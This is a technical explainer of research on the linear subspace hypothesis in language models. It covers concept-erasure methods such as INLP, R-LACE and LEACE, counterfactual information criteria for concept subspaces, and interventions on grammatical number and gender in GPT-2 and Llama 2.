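# A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing and the Linear Subspace Hypothesis

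## The linear subspace hypothesis and the methods that erase a concept

The linear subspace hypothesis is the claim that all the information a language model's representations carry about a concept, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, lies in a linear subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space through the origin). In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how to measure whether a given subspace contains all of that information, and whether changing a representation only inside the subspace changes the concept in the next word. In GPT-2 and Llama 2, a single dimension was enough to control whether English verbs were singular or plural with nearly the models' normal accuracy, although it held only part of the information about grammatical number. The same procedure failed for grammatical gender in French.

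### Representations, projections and information

A language model encodes the text so far as a vector h of d numbers, called the representation, and uses h to compute a probability for every possible next word. A concept is a property with a finite set of values, such as verbal number, which is either singular or plural.

Given a linear subspace, every h splits uniquely into a sum h = h∥ + h⊥, where h∥ lies in the subspace and h⊥ is perpendicular to it. The orthogonal projection matrix P keeps only the perpendicular part, so Ph = h⊥. If the subspace is the line spanned by a unit vector v, then Ph = h − (v·h)v, which is h without its component along v.

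Mutual information measures how much one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For a concept C and a representation H, both treated as random variables, it is

I(C; H) = Σ p(c, h) log [ p(c, h) / ( p(c) p(h) ) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of a concept value and a representation. It is zero exactly when C and H are independent. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a concept with two equally likely values carries at most one bit.

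A good concept subspace has to contain all the information that the full representation carries about the concept, and projecting it out has to leave none behind. An example adapted from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows that a subspace can meet the second condition without meeting the first. Suppose a model has d = 2 and produces only four representations, all equally often: (1, 2) and (−1, 0) before a plural verb, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) before a singular one. The whole vector determines the number, so I(C; H) is one bit. The first coordinate alone carries no information about number, since 1 and −1 each occur as often with plural as with singular. The second coordinate carries half a bit, because 2 and −2 determine the number but 0, which occurs half the time, is equally likely with either. If the candidate concept subspace is the vertical axis, projecting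 it out therefore leaves no information about number, but the subspace itself contains only half the information in the full vector.

### Origin in work on gender bias

The hypothesis goes back to work on word embeddings, which assign each word one vector regardless of context. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, wanted to remove gender stereotypes from these vectors. They took pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "he" and "she", and subtracted the pair's mean from each word's vector. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to get a "gender subspace". In a step they called neutralizing, they subtracted from a word's vector its projection onto that subspace.

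The method works only if gender bias occupies a linear subspace. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) named and tested this unstated assumption in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*. They rebuilt the procedure with kernels, functions that implicitly map vectors into a much larger space, so a flat subspace there can correspond to a curved surface in the original space. If gender bias were curved, the kernel version should have removed more of it, but it did not. In one test, they trained a non-linear classifier to tell male-biased from female-biased words. Its accuracy on word2vec embeddings was 97.4% before any correction, 70.2% after the linear correction and between 71.5% and 72.0% after the kernel corrections.

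Vargas and Cotterell took this as evidence for the hypothesis, while allowing that some other non-linear technique might do better. However, the comparison shows only that their non-linear alternatives had no advantage over a linear subspace. A classifier was still right 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, so the linear subspace did not contain all the information. Later formulations of the hypothesis require that it does. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues state the hypothesis for gender as a subspace that fully contains the information, and note that the idea extends to any concept. Guerner and colleagues apply the same requirement to the representations of language models.

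### Decoding a concept and using it

The usual way to look for a concept in a model is to train a probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from the model's representations. High accuracy shows that the representations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, call an encoding spurious if a probe can read it but the model doesn't use it, and functional if the model relies on it. Decodability is necessary for use, since a model cannot use information its representations lack, but it is far from sufficient. They cite an earlier result that, under a weak assumption, contextual representations hold as much information as the sentence itself, so a strong enough probe can find almost any property of the sentence in them.

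Amnesic probing tests by intervention whether a model uses a property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased a property such as part of speech from a model's representations, ran the rest of the model on the altered vectors, and measured how much its word predictions changed. If the predictions do not change, the model was not using the property in that form. In their experiments, high probing accuracy did not predict whether erasure would hurt the model's word predictions.

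Lasri and colleagues applied the idea to grammatical number in BERT, a 12-layer model trained to fill in masked words. Their task requires the model to use number to prefer "goes" to "go" in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys [blank] to the movies". Erasing number from the representation of the subject noun hurt performance only in the layers up to the eighth, and erasing it at the masked verb did so only after the ninth. They place the transfer from noun to verb between the third and eighth layers, and found that most of the information passes through other words in the sentence. BERT also encoded number separately for nouns and verbs. A projection fitted on nouns did no harm when they applied it to masked verbs, and neither did one fitted on verbs when they applied it to nouns. The projections therefore do not hurt performance simply by damaging the vector in general. The result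 also complicates the hypothesis, because a model may encode number in several subspaces, one for each kind of word.

All of this depends on an erasure method that removes the concept and little else. INLP, R-LACE and LEACE all aim for linear guardedness, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than one that ignores the representation.

### INLP

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, is the eraser in both of these BERT studies. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, describe a simple loop:

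1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept. For a concept with two values, its decision depends on a single weight vector w.
2. Project every representation onto the space perpendicular to w, using the matrix I − wwᵀ/‖w‖². The classifier's score is now the same for every input.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until no classifier beats a guess at the most common value.

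The final eraser is the product of all the projections, and each round removes one dimension. This product is itself an orthogonal projection because each new w is perpendicular to the earlier ones. Without that condition, a product of projections might not be a projection.

One round of INLP is rarely enough, as the four-point example shows. The linear classifier with the widest margin has the weight vector (−1, 1), so it subtracts the first coordinate from the second, which gives +1 for every plural and −1 for every singular. Projecting out that direction leaves the sum of the coordinates, which is 3 or −1 for plurals and 1 or −3 for singulars. A threshold at 2 still classifies three of the four points correctly. INLP therefore runs a second round, which removes the only remaining dimension and with it the whole representation, even though removing the vertical axis alone would have erased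 the concept.

INLP has similar drawbacks on real vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of it on word embeddings, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy, as expected, because INLP guards only against linear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues later repeated amnesic probing for part of speech in BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions and still left the concept partly decodable, whereas LEACE needed to remove only 17. The conclusion also depended on the method, since erasure harmed the model most at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE. Because INLP removed so many dimensions, we can't tell how much of its effect came from losing part of speech.

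### R-LACE

Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, or R-LACE, replaces the loop with one optimization problem. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* sets it up as a minimax game between a linear classifier with weights θ and an orthogonal projection P that may remove only a fixed number k of dimensions:

min over θ, max over P, of E[ loss(θᵀPH, C) ].

In this game, θ minimizes the classifier's prediction error and P maximizes it. At the solution, P removes the k dimensions whose removal most increases the best linear classifier's error. For some loss functions, the game has a closed-form solution; for others, the method alternates gradient steps on θ and P. Projection matrices of a given rank do not form a convex set, so the optimization runs over a larger convex set that contains them (the "relaxation" in the name) and converts the result to a true projection at the end.

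R-LACE improves on INLP by choosing P against every classifier that could be trained after the projection, whereas INLP removes whatever direction its current classifier uses. In the four-point example with k = 1, R-LACE removes the vertical axis and keeps the horizontal one. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, R-LACE brought decoding close to chance with a small edit, and INLP did not.

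### LEACE

Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, needs no training loop. It rests on a theorem that ties linear guardedness to simple averages. For a concept whose values all have positive probability, the following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any loss that is convex in the prediction.
- The mean representation is the same for every value of the concept.
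- Every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the concept.

Each value c of the concept has an indicator that is 1 when the concept has that value and 0 otherwise. The covariance of coordinate Hᵢ with this indicator is p(c) · (E[Hᵢ | c] − E[Hᵢ]). Since p(c) is positive, the covariance is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean.

When all classes have the same mean, no linear predictor can beat the best constant predictor. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, so within each class a linear predictor's expected loss is at least the loss of its prediction at the class mean. If the means are equal, that prediction is the same for every class, and a constant predictor that outputs it does at least as well. For the converse, consider logistic regression, which uses the cross-entropy loss, on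 a concept C coded 0 or 1. The best constant predictor outputs the base rate p, where the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is E[(p − C)H], or minus the covariance of H and C. If the constant predictor is optimal, this gradient must be zero, so the covariance is zero too.

"No linear classifier can find the concept" is thus shorthand for a statement about convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose a linear score is always 0 for singular, and for plural is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 the rest. The means are equal, yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies five cases out of six correctly if singular and plural are equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can also be informative by AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks one group above another, when the means are equal. The linear subspace hypothesis is about mutual information,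 which can also be above zero when the means are equal.

Many transformations equalize the class means. LEACE is the affine one (a matrix plus a constant shift) that moves the representations least, in mean squared distance. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of H and Σ_HC for the matrix of covariances between H and the concept. The formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − E[H]).

W is the whitening matrix, the pseudoinverse of the square root of Σ, which rescales the data to equal variance in all directions. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the columns of WΣ_HC. The formula subtracts the mean from h, whitens the result, picks out the part that correlates with the concept, undoes the whitening, and subtracts that part from the original h.

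### Oblique and orthogonal projection

Q is an orthogonal projection in the whitened space, but in the original space the matrix I − W⁺QW is generally an oblique projection. Applying it twice is the same as applying it once, but it does not move points at right angles to the space they land in. Belrose and colleagues emphasize this because earlier work had assumed that erasers should be orthogonal. Guardedness constrains only which directions the matrix sends to zero, so LEACE can choose where the points land to keep them close to their original positions.

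For a concept with two values the formula simplifies. Let δ be the difference between the two class means, and let Σ be invertible. Then

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − E[H])] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

LEACE moves every point along δ, by an amount that depends on the point's component along a different vector, Σ⁻¹δ, which corrects the mean difference for correlations among the coordinates. The two directions are the same only if δ is an eigenvector of Σ, which is rarely exactly true of real data. In the four-point example, δ points along (0, 1) and Σ⁻¹δ along (−1, 1). LEACE computes the number as h₂ − h₁ and subtracts it from h₂, which sends (h₁, h₂) to (h₁, h₁). The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for the orthogonal projection that deletes the second coordinate.

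The choice also determines how much information is on each side of the split. For the four points, the mutual information with number is as follows.

| Split | Bits in the part removed | Bits in the part kept |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, removing the mean difference (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Orthogonal, removing the reading direction (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Oblique, as in LEACE | 1 | 0 |

Only the oblique split puts all the information about the concept on one side. No orthogonal split can do so here because the coordinates are correlated. Guerner and colleagues address this difficulty by changing how they measure information.

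*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) presents Mean Projection, an orthogonal eraser that does have the full linear guarantee. It projects out δ itself, and a single projection guarded gender in word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. For two-valued concepts, it coincides with spectral attribute removal (SAL), another orthogonal method. These orthogonal methods do more damage to everything else than LEACE does. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL.

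Guerner and colleagues define P as an orthogonal projection matrix and state all their criteria for a concept subspace in terms of it. They write only "We find P using LEACE" about its source, and do not explain how they get an orthogonal matrix from a method whose solution is generally oblique. They also describe LEACE as maximizing a cross-entropy loss with respect to P, which fits the projection's side of the R-LACE game better than a closed-form formula. They may have taken the span of δ, which would amount to Mean Projection, or used the oblique matrix unchanged, in which case h∥ and h⊥ are not perpendicular and the definitions do not strictly apply. Their table does not show how they obtained P, since every split in it removes a single dimension.

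## Measuring and setting a concept inside a subspace

Researchers using erasure methods evaluate a subspace by removing it and testing what a trained classifier can still recover. To avoid needing an extra classifier, Guerner and colleagues built their measure from the language model's next-word probabilities.

### Information in the model's own words

The measure starts from a joint distribution over the next word X, its concept value C and the representation H that produced the word. To draw a sample, let the model generate text up to some point, record h, draw the next word x from the model's distribution p(x | h), and look up the concept value of x. For verbal number, "walks" is singular and "walk" is plural. Most words are neither, and Guerner and colleagues leave them out of their calculations. The model's prediction about the concept is then

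p(c | h) = Σ p(x | h), summed over the words x with value c.

This and the frequency of each h in the model's text give every term in the formula for I(C; H). Replacing H with H∥ or H⊥ measures what the subspace or its complement contains.

Guerner and colleagues call the measure intrinsic because it uses the model's own output layer, rather than a probe, to extract the concept from h. However, the measure is still correlational, so it can attribute information to a component even when the model does not use that information.

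### When the verb gives the number away

Guerner and colleagues use a toy model to show the problem. The model produces only two words, "goes" with probability 0.7 and "walk" with probability 0.3. Its representations have two coordinates. The horizontal one encodes the verb (1 for "go", −1 for "walk"), and the vertical one encodes the number (1 for singular, −1 for plural). The only representations that occur are (1, 1) before "goes" and (−1, −1) before "walk". The vertical axis is the correct concept subspace, because changing that coordinate alone would turn "goes" into "go".

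The full representation determines the number, so I(C; H) equals the whole uncertainty about number:

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits.

Removing the vertical axis leaves only the verb's identity. But "go" is always singular in this text and "walk" is always plural, so I(C; H⊥) is still 0.88 bits. Removing the horizontal axis, which is the wrong one, also leaves 0.88 bits, so the correlational measure doesn't distinguish the two axes.

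With just two points, P can bring I(C; H⊥) to zero by removing only the diagonal line through them, since both points have the same coordinate perpendicular to it. Guerner and colleagues say that P must remove everything. Their objection that minimizing correlational information leads to the wrong subspace still holds, because removing the diagonal also destroys the information about the verb. Mean Projection and LEACE would remove the same diagonal, since it is the direction of the difference between the class means.

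The example adapts an argument by Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They considered an ideal case in which some coordinates encode only the concept, others encode only the model's main task, and the concept coordinates alone classify the concept perfectly. They proved that a classifier trained for the widest margin still gives weight to the task coordinates if these help to separate the examples closest to its boundary. This happens in the toy model because a boundary that uses only number is at distance 1 from both points, while a boundary perpendicular to the diagonal is at distance √2, so training for the widest margin selects the second.

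For INLP, Kumar and colleagues proved that the first projection then mixes or damages the task coordinates, that later projections can't repair this, and that enough rounds can destroy the whole representation. To test this, they trained classifiers that did not use the concept, so a correct eraser should have left their accuracy unchanged. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP reduced this classifier to random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data. On two Twitter tasks, each with two possible answers, accuracy fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded from these drops that the classifiers relied on the concept.

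### Drawing the components independently

The correlational measure is even less informative in a real model than in the toy case. There are only countably many texts, so there are only countably many representations. Projecting them loses information only if two different representations land on the same point, and for almost every line through the origin, this doesn't happen whether we project onto the line or onto its complement. By this measure, a line chosen at random would therefore contain all the information about number, and so would its complement.

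Guerner and colleagues respond by breaking the link between the components. They draw h∥ from one text and h⊥ from another, independently, and let the model choose a word from the combined vector:

q(x, h∥, h⊥) = p(x | h∥ + h⊥) p(h∥) p(h⊥).

They call this the counterfactual distribution, and they look up C from the word as before. Counterfactual information, written I_q, is mutual information under q. In the toy case, with the vertical axis as the concept subspace, q spreads the probability over four words:

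| | Singular (0.7) | Plural (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| **"go" (0.7)** | "goes", 0.49 | "go", 0.21 |
| **"walk" (0.3)** | "walks", 0.21 | "walk", 0.09 |

Singular now has probability 0.7 whichever verb occurs (0.49/0.70 and 0.21/0.30), so the verb carries no information about number. Removing the correct axis therefore gives I_q(C; H⊥) = 0, while removing the wrong axis leaves the number coordinate in place and gives 0.88 bits.

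Two of these four words come from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), representations that the toy model never produces by itself. The calculation assumes that the model would output "go" for the first and "walks" for the second. If it output "goes" and "walk" instead, the horizontal axis would control number and the results for the two axes would be reversed. Counterfactual information therefore depends on the model's outputs for new combinations, which cannot be determined from statistics of its ordinary text.

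A real model may respond to such combinations in ways it never does on real text. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that recombining coordinates usually takes some vectors outside the natural range. Suppose the representations fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc because it is r√2 from the center. The same happens with almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured such shifts in three common intervention methods, including cases where the altered model behaved as intended. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network, but it can make results misleading if it activates computations that ordinary text does not. They demonstrated harmful shifts only in synthetic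 examples, so these shifts are a possible source of error in I_q, but nobody has shown that they distort the results for number or gender.

### Four criteria for a concept subspace

A subspace could hold all the information about number and still be a poor concept subspace, for instance if it also held the identity of the verb. Guerner and colleagues therefore use two criteria for the concept and two for everything else. In each, the quantity should be below some small ε, and the ideal value is zero:

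- **Counterfactual erasure**, I_q(C; H⊥): the complement carries no information about the concept.
- **Encapsulation**, I_q(C; H) − I_q(C; H∥): the concept component carries as much information about the concept as the full representation.
- **Containment**, I_q(X; H∥ | C): once the concept value is known, the concept component gives no further information about the next word.
- **Stability**, I_q(X; H | C) − I_q(X; H⊥ | C): once the concept value is known, the complement gives as much information about the next word as the full representation.

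The bar in the last two means that the mutual information is computed separately for each concept value and then averaged. For the toy model, the values in bits are:

| Quantity | Removing the number axis | Removing the verb axis | Removing the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational information, I(C; H⊥) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Counterfactual erasure | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Encapsulation | 0 | 0.88 − 0 = 0.88 | 0.88 − 0.88 = 0 |
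| Containment | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Stability | 0.88 − 0.88 = 0 | 0.88 − 0 = 0.88 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

When the verb axis is the candidate, all the information about number stays in the complement and none is in the candidate subspace. Once the number is known, the remaining uncertainty about the word is which verb it is. This is again 0.88 bits, all of it inside the candidate subspace. The verb axis therefore fails all four criteria.

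The diagonal passes all four, although it mixes number with the verb. Its perpendicular component is the same for both representations, so drawing the components independently creates no new combinations and q is identical to the original distribution. On this text, the counterfactual measure can therefore rule out the verb axis but not the diagonal. A good score is more convincing when the text is more varied. If this text also contained "go" and "walks", the perpendicular component would vary with number, and the diagonal would fail counterfactual erasure.

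Even when the two components are independent, they may carry information about a concept only jointly. In English, an added -s usually marks the plural on nouns but the singular on verbs. Suppose one component encodes whether the next word is a noun or a verb, the other encodes whether it is singular or plural, and all four combinations are equally likely. Let the concept be whether the word ends in -s. Neither component alone gives any information about the ending, but together they determine it through an exclusive or. I_q(C; H∥) and I_q(C; H⊥) are therefore both zero, while I_q(C; H) is one bit. Counterfactual erasure is perfect in this case, even though the subspace alone contains no information about the concept.

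This failure shows up in the encapsulation gap, which is one bit here. Encapsulation is the stricter criterion in general. By the chain rule for mutual information, the encapsulation gap equals I_q(C; H⊥ | H∥), the information the complement adds once h∥ is known. Because h∥ and h⊥ are independent under q, this is never smaller than I_q(C; H⊥). Any subspace that satisfies encapsulation therefore also satisfies counterfactual erasure, but not the reverse. Guerner and colleagues prove that when both quantities are exactly zero, the information in the two components adds up to the total.

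*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) uses four similar measures, based on what can be decoded from representations. Retention is how much information about the concept is inside the subspace, and leakage is how much is outside it. Purity is how much information the subspace holds about other concepts, and interference is how much manipulating the subspace affects those concepts. The paper uses "containment" for retention and leakage together, which is closer to what Guerner and colleagues call encapsulation and counterfactual erasure.

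### Setting the concept from outside

In an ordinary language model, the text determines h, h determines the probabilities of the next word, and the concept value is a label that we attach to the word afterwards. Changing the label would not change the word. To treat the concept as something one can set, Guerner and colleagues propose a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, where the concept is a latent (unobserved) variable that takes its value before the word does:

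1. The text makes some concept values more likely than others, and C takes one of them at random.
2. The text determines h⊥, while C influences h∥.
3. The two components add up to h, and the model draws the next word from p(x | h).

The text influences both C and h⊥, which explains why they are correlated. A do-intervention, a notion from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, sets C to a chosen value c and so cuts the arrow from the text to C. The next word then has the distribution

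p(x | h⊥, do(C = c)) = Σ p(x | h⊥ + (I − P)g) p(g | c),

where the sum runs over representations g of other texts with concept value c. In practice, one keeps h⊥ from the current text, takes the concept component (I − P)g from a text with the desired value, adds the two, and reads off the model's word probabilities. Repeating this for many such texts and averaging the probabilities gives the result.

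In the toy model, a text with h = (1, 1) leads the model to output "goes". If the concept subspace is the number axis, then h⊥ = (1, 0). Adding the concept component from a plural text, (0, −1), gives (1, −1), and the model outputs "go". If the concept subspace is the diagonal instead, h⊥ is (0, 0) and the plural component is (−1, −1), so the model outputs "walk", which has the intended number but is a different verb.

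The word "counterfactual" is used more loosely here than in Pearl's theory, which places association, intervention and counterfactuals on separate levels. An intervention shows how an altered model would behave in general, while a counterfactual is what one particular sentence would have been if the model had been altered but every chance event had turned out the same way. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) classes the projections of Guerner and colleagues as interventions. Svete and Cotterell worked on both papers. To get true counterfactuals, the 2024 paper treats each chosen word as the one with the highest total of score plus random noise, infers noise that is consistent with the original sentence, and generates again from the altered model with the same noise. It found that common interventions had side effects, such as gender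 interventions that changed unrelated parts of a text.

### Conditioning on a concept

Another way to control a concept is to keep the model as it is and favor the words that suit the desired value. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, do this with Bayes' rule:

p(next word | text, a) ∝ p(a | text and next word) · p(next word | text).

Here a is the desired attribute, such as formality. For each candidate word, a separate classifier uses the text so far and that word to estimate the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. The method multiplies this estimate by the model's probability for the word and rescales the products to sum to one.

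Guerner and colleagues contrast their intervention with Yang and Klein's method, but their version of its formula differs from the original. In their version, the classifier's only input is the concept component of h, which encodes the text before the next word. Its estimate is therefore the same for every candidate word, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, and the model's probabilities don't change. Yang and Klein's classifier can change them because its input also includes the candidate word.

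Conditioning selects among words using the probabilities the model already gives them, while an intervention changes the representation that produces those probabilities. Suppose a model gives "goes" a probability of 0.90, "go" 0.02 and "walk" 0.08. Conditioning on a plural verb leaves "go" with 0.2 and "walk" with 0.8, so the most likely verb changes from "go" to "walk". An intervention with the right concept subspace would keep the preference for "go" and change only its number. Conditioning can still be an effective method of control. In a test of completing Shakespearean couplets with the right meter, rhyme and sentence ending, the conditioning method FUDGE succeeded in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a model fine-tuned for the task. But its success gives no evidence about where the language model encodes the attribute, or whether it does so in a subspace.

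### What the causal theorem assumes

Guerner and colleagues connect the graph to their criteria with a theorem. It concerns the distribution

p_do(x, h⊥, h∥, c) = p(x | h⊥, h∥) p(h⊥) p(h∥ | c) p(c),

which describes the model after an intervention on C. Under this distribution, all four criteria hold for every ε > 0. For counterfactual erasure the proof is short: summing over x and h∥ leaves p(h⊥) p(c), so C and h⊥ are independent and their mutual information is zero.

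This argument works for any projection matrix P, because the graph already assumes that C does not affect h⊥. If we assumed the graph for the verb axis of the toy model, the theorem would imply a value of zero for every criterion, but the model's responses give 0.88 bits. The theorem therefore shows what follows if the graph is true of a model, but gives no reason to think that it is. The theorem also treats C as a cause that comes before the word, whereas in the measured quantities C is a label derived from the word.

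Real transformers differ from the graph in at least one way, because the text completely determines h and a separate random choice of the concept cannot influence it. After "The sheep", for example, both "walks" and "walk" are possible. In the graph, the choice of singular or plural comes first and leads to a different h in each case. A transformer computes a single h that gives both verbs some probability, and the grammatical number is not settled until it draws a word. Guerner and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and consider it minor. Ravfogel and colleagues instead treat h as a deterministic function of the text and assign all the randomness to the choice of words.

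The proof of containment also assumes that C completely determines h∥, so that all singular texts share one concept component and all plural texts share another, as in the toy model. Suppose instead that some plural texts have a strong concept component, which gives plural verbs a probability of 0.9, and others have a weak one, which gives them a probability of 0.6. Knowing that C is plural would not tell us which component a text has, so the component would still carry information about the next word. Containment would then fail, and so would the proof of stability, which relies on the same step.

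The first version of the paper stated this assumption separately as the constant concept subspace hypothesis, under which (I − P)h depends only on the concept value. It described the hypothesis as the special case in which the text has no direct influence on h∥, and said that it probably would not hold completely in practice. If the text does influence h∥ directly, it remains a common cause of h∥ and h⊥ even after an intervention on C, so h∥ and h⊥ may not have the independence that the theorem requires. The intervention formula does not require h∥ to be constant for each concept value, because it averages over many texts with the desired value. One can therefore test whether replacing h∥ changes the number of the next verb without first accepting the graph.

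## Results on GPT-2 and Llama 2

Guerner and colleagues applied their criteria to English verbal number, French grammatical gender and the sentiment of restaurant reviews. For number they used two English models, GPT-2 large (1,280-dimensional representations) and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (4,096-dimensional representations). For gender they used a small French version of GPT-2.

### Words and data

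Guerner and colleagues defined each concept with lists of word pairs, such as the verb forms "absorbs" and "absorb" for number and the adjectives "actif" and "active" for gender. The data are pieces of natural text, each with the word that came next (the "fact") and the same word with the opposite concept value (the "foil"). After "The kids", for example, the fact could be "walk" and the foil "walks". They fitted LEACE on one part of these data and kept another for testing.

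The experiments drop words with neither value, which the formal definition labels "n/a", so each concept has two values and a one-dimensional subspace. The results therefore concern which number a verb takes, not whether the model expects a verb. The word lists are also an imperfect guide to number, because some of the singular verbs, such as "accounts" and "addresses", can also be plural nouns spelled the same way.

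The four sentiment concepts (ambiance, food, noise and service) come from CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews that Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues released in 2022. Guerner and colleagues wrote five prompts for each concept, such as "The atmosphere was", and listed positive and negative adjectives that could follow, such as "cozy" and "dingy". The noise concept is about approval rather than volume, since "lively" and "quiet" are both positive, while "deafening" and "silent" are both negative. The lists also overlap, with "warm" positive for ambiance, food and service, and "unpleasant" negative for ambiance, food and noise. A direction fitted to opinions about food may therefore partly encode approval in general, and none of the four criteria tests for this.

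### Editing the last representation

All the interventions on number and gender act on the last hidden state, the vector that the model has computed after its final layer. Only the output layer remains. It gives each token (a word or part of a word) a score equal to the inner product of h with a fixed vector for that token, and then turns the scores into probabilities. If "walks" and "walk" are single tokens with output vectors a and b, the model's preference between them is

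log [ p(walks | h) / p(walk | h) ] = (a − b)·h.

Let v be a unit vector along the concept subspace and s the coordinate of h along it, so that h = h⊥ + sv. The preference is then

(a − b)·h⊥ + s (a − b)·v.

Replacing the concept component changes only the scalar s. To turn "walks" into "walk", the new s has to outweigh any remaining bias toward the singular in the first term. For any single pair of words, the direction a − b is always enough. The experiment is informative because it uses the same v for every verb on the list, which can work only if the differences between singular and plural output vectors share a component.

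The test shows much less about earlier layers. By the last hidden state, the model has already identified the subject and determined the verb's grammatical number. In earlier layers, GPT-2 and Llama 2 could encode number in several subspaces, as BERT does for nouns and verbs, or in a curved encoding, and map it onto a single line only at the end.

One advantage of acting so late is that an artificial combination of components can't set off the misleading computations that Grant and colleagues warned about, because no later layers remain. The output layer may still assign unusual probabilities to such a combination, though.

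When a word has several tokens, Guerner and colleagues alter only the representation that produces the first token, which limits what the intervention can do. If a model wrote "absorbs" as "absorb" followed by "s", the singular and plural forms would begin with the same token, and the choice between them would come after the edit.

### How much information the subspace holds

To compare concepts, Guerner and colleagues turn the four criteria into ratios with an ideal value of 1:

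- **Counterfactual erasure:** 1 − I_q(C; H⊥) / I(C; H)
- **Encapsulation:** I_q(C; H∥) / I(C; H)
- **Containment:** 1 − I_q(X; H∥ | C) / I(X; H | C)
- **Stability:** I_q(X; H⊥ | C) / I(X; H | C)

The March 2025 version of the paper gives these scores for number and gender, with means over all concepts and models, including sentiment:

| Concept and model | Counterfactual erasure | Encapsulation |
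|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Mean over all cases | 0.64 | 0.50 |

For number, the one-dimensional subspace holds about half of the information and its complement keeps about a quarter. For gender, the subspace holds 34% and the complement keeps 43%, so more of the information lies outside the supposed gender subspace than inside it.

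In GPT-2 large, the subspace contains 52% of the information about number and its complement contains 22%, which leaves 26% unaccounted for. Some of the remainder may exist only in the combination of the two components, as in the earlier example of the word ending in -s. The model's predictions of number may also be less certain when it receives artificial combinations, in which case there is less information to divide. The published scores do not distinguish these explanations.

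Some of the ratios are greater than 1 because the numerators use the counterfactual distribution, where the components are independent, and the denominators use the original one. If both used the same distribution, no ratio could exceed 1, since a part of a representation cannot carry more information than the whole. In the original text of the toy model with "goes" and "walk", number already determines the verb, so once the number is known the representation adds nothing and I(X; H | C) is zero. Under the counterfactual distribution, both verbs occur with both numbers, and the complement carries 0.88 bits about the verb. The stability ratio would then divide 0.88 by zero. Correlations in real text are weaker, but they can still make the denominator smaller than the numerator. A score near 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the subspace is nearly ideal.

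Mean containment is 0.77 and mean stability is 0.83. On average, a single dimension therefore carries 23% as much information about the next word, beyond the word's concept value, as the full representation does in ordinary text. Guerner and colleagues take this as a sign that concept features correlate strongly with other features. The output layer may also contribute, because moving h along v raises the scores of some singular verbs more than others, so the coordinate s also affects which verb the model chooses. Guerner and colleagues describe the damage to other information as minimal for number and gender.

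### Choosing between "walk" and "walks"

The forced-choice test asks whether the model gives a higher probability to the fact or to the foil. Guerner and colleagues measured this in three conditions:

1. With the original representation, the model is right if it prefers the fact.
2. After erasure, the model is again right if it prefers the fact, but its probabilities are now an average over concept components from many other texts.
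3. Under the do-intervention, the model is right if it prefers the form with the value they set, whatever the text calls for. After "The kids", setting the concept to singular should make "walks" more probable than "walk".

Erasing number lowered accuracy mainly on plural verbs, which are the minority in the data. This is expected if the erasure succeeded. Most of the concept components in the average come from singular texts, so a model with no other information about number leans towards the singular everywhere and makes its errors mainly on plural verbs.

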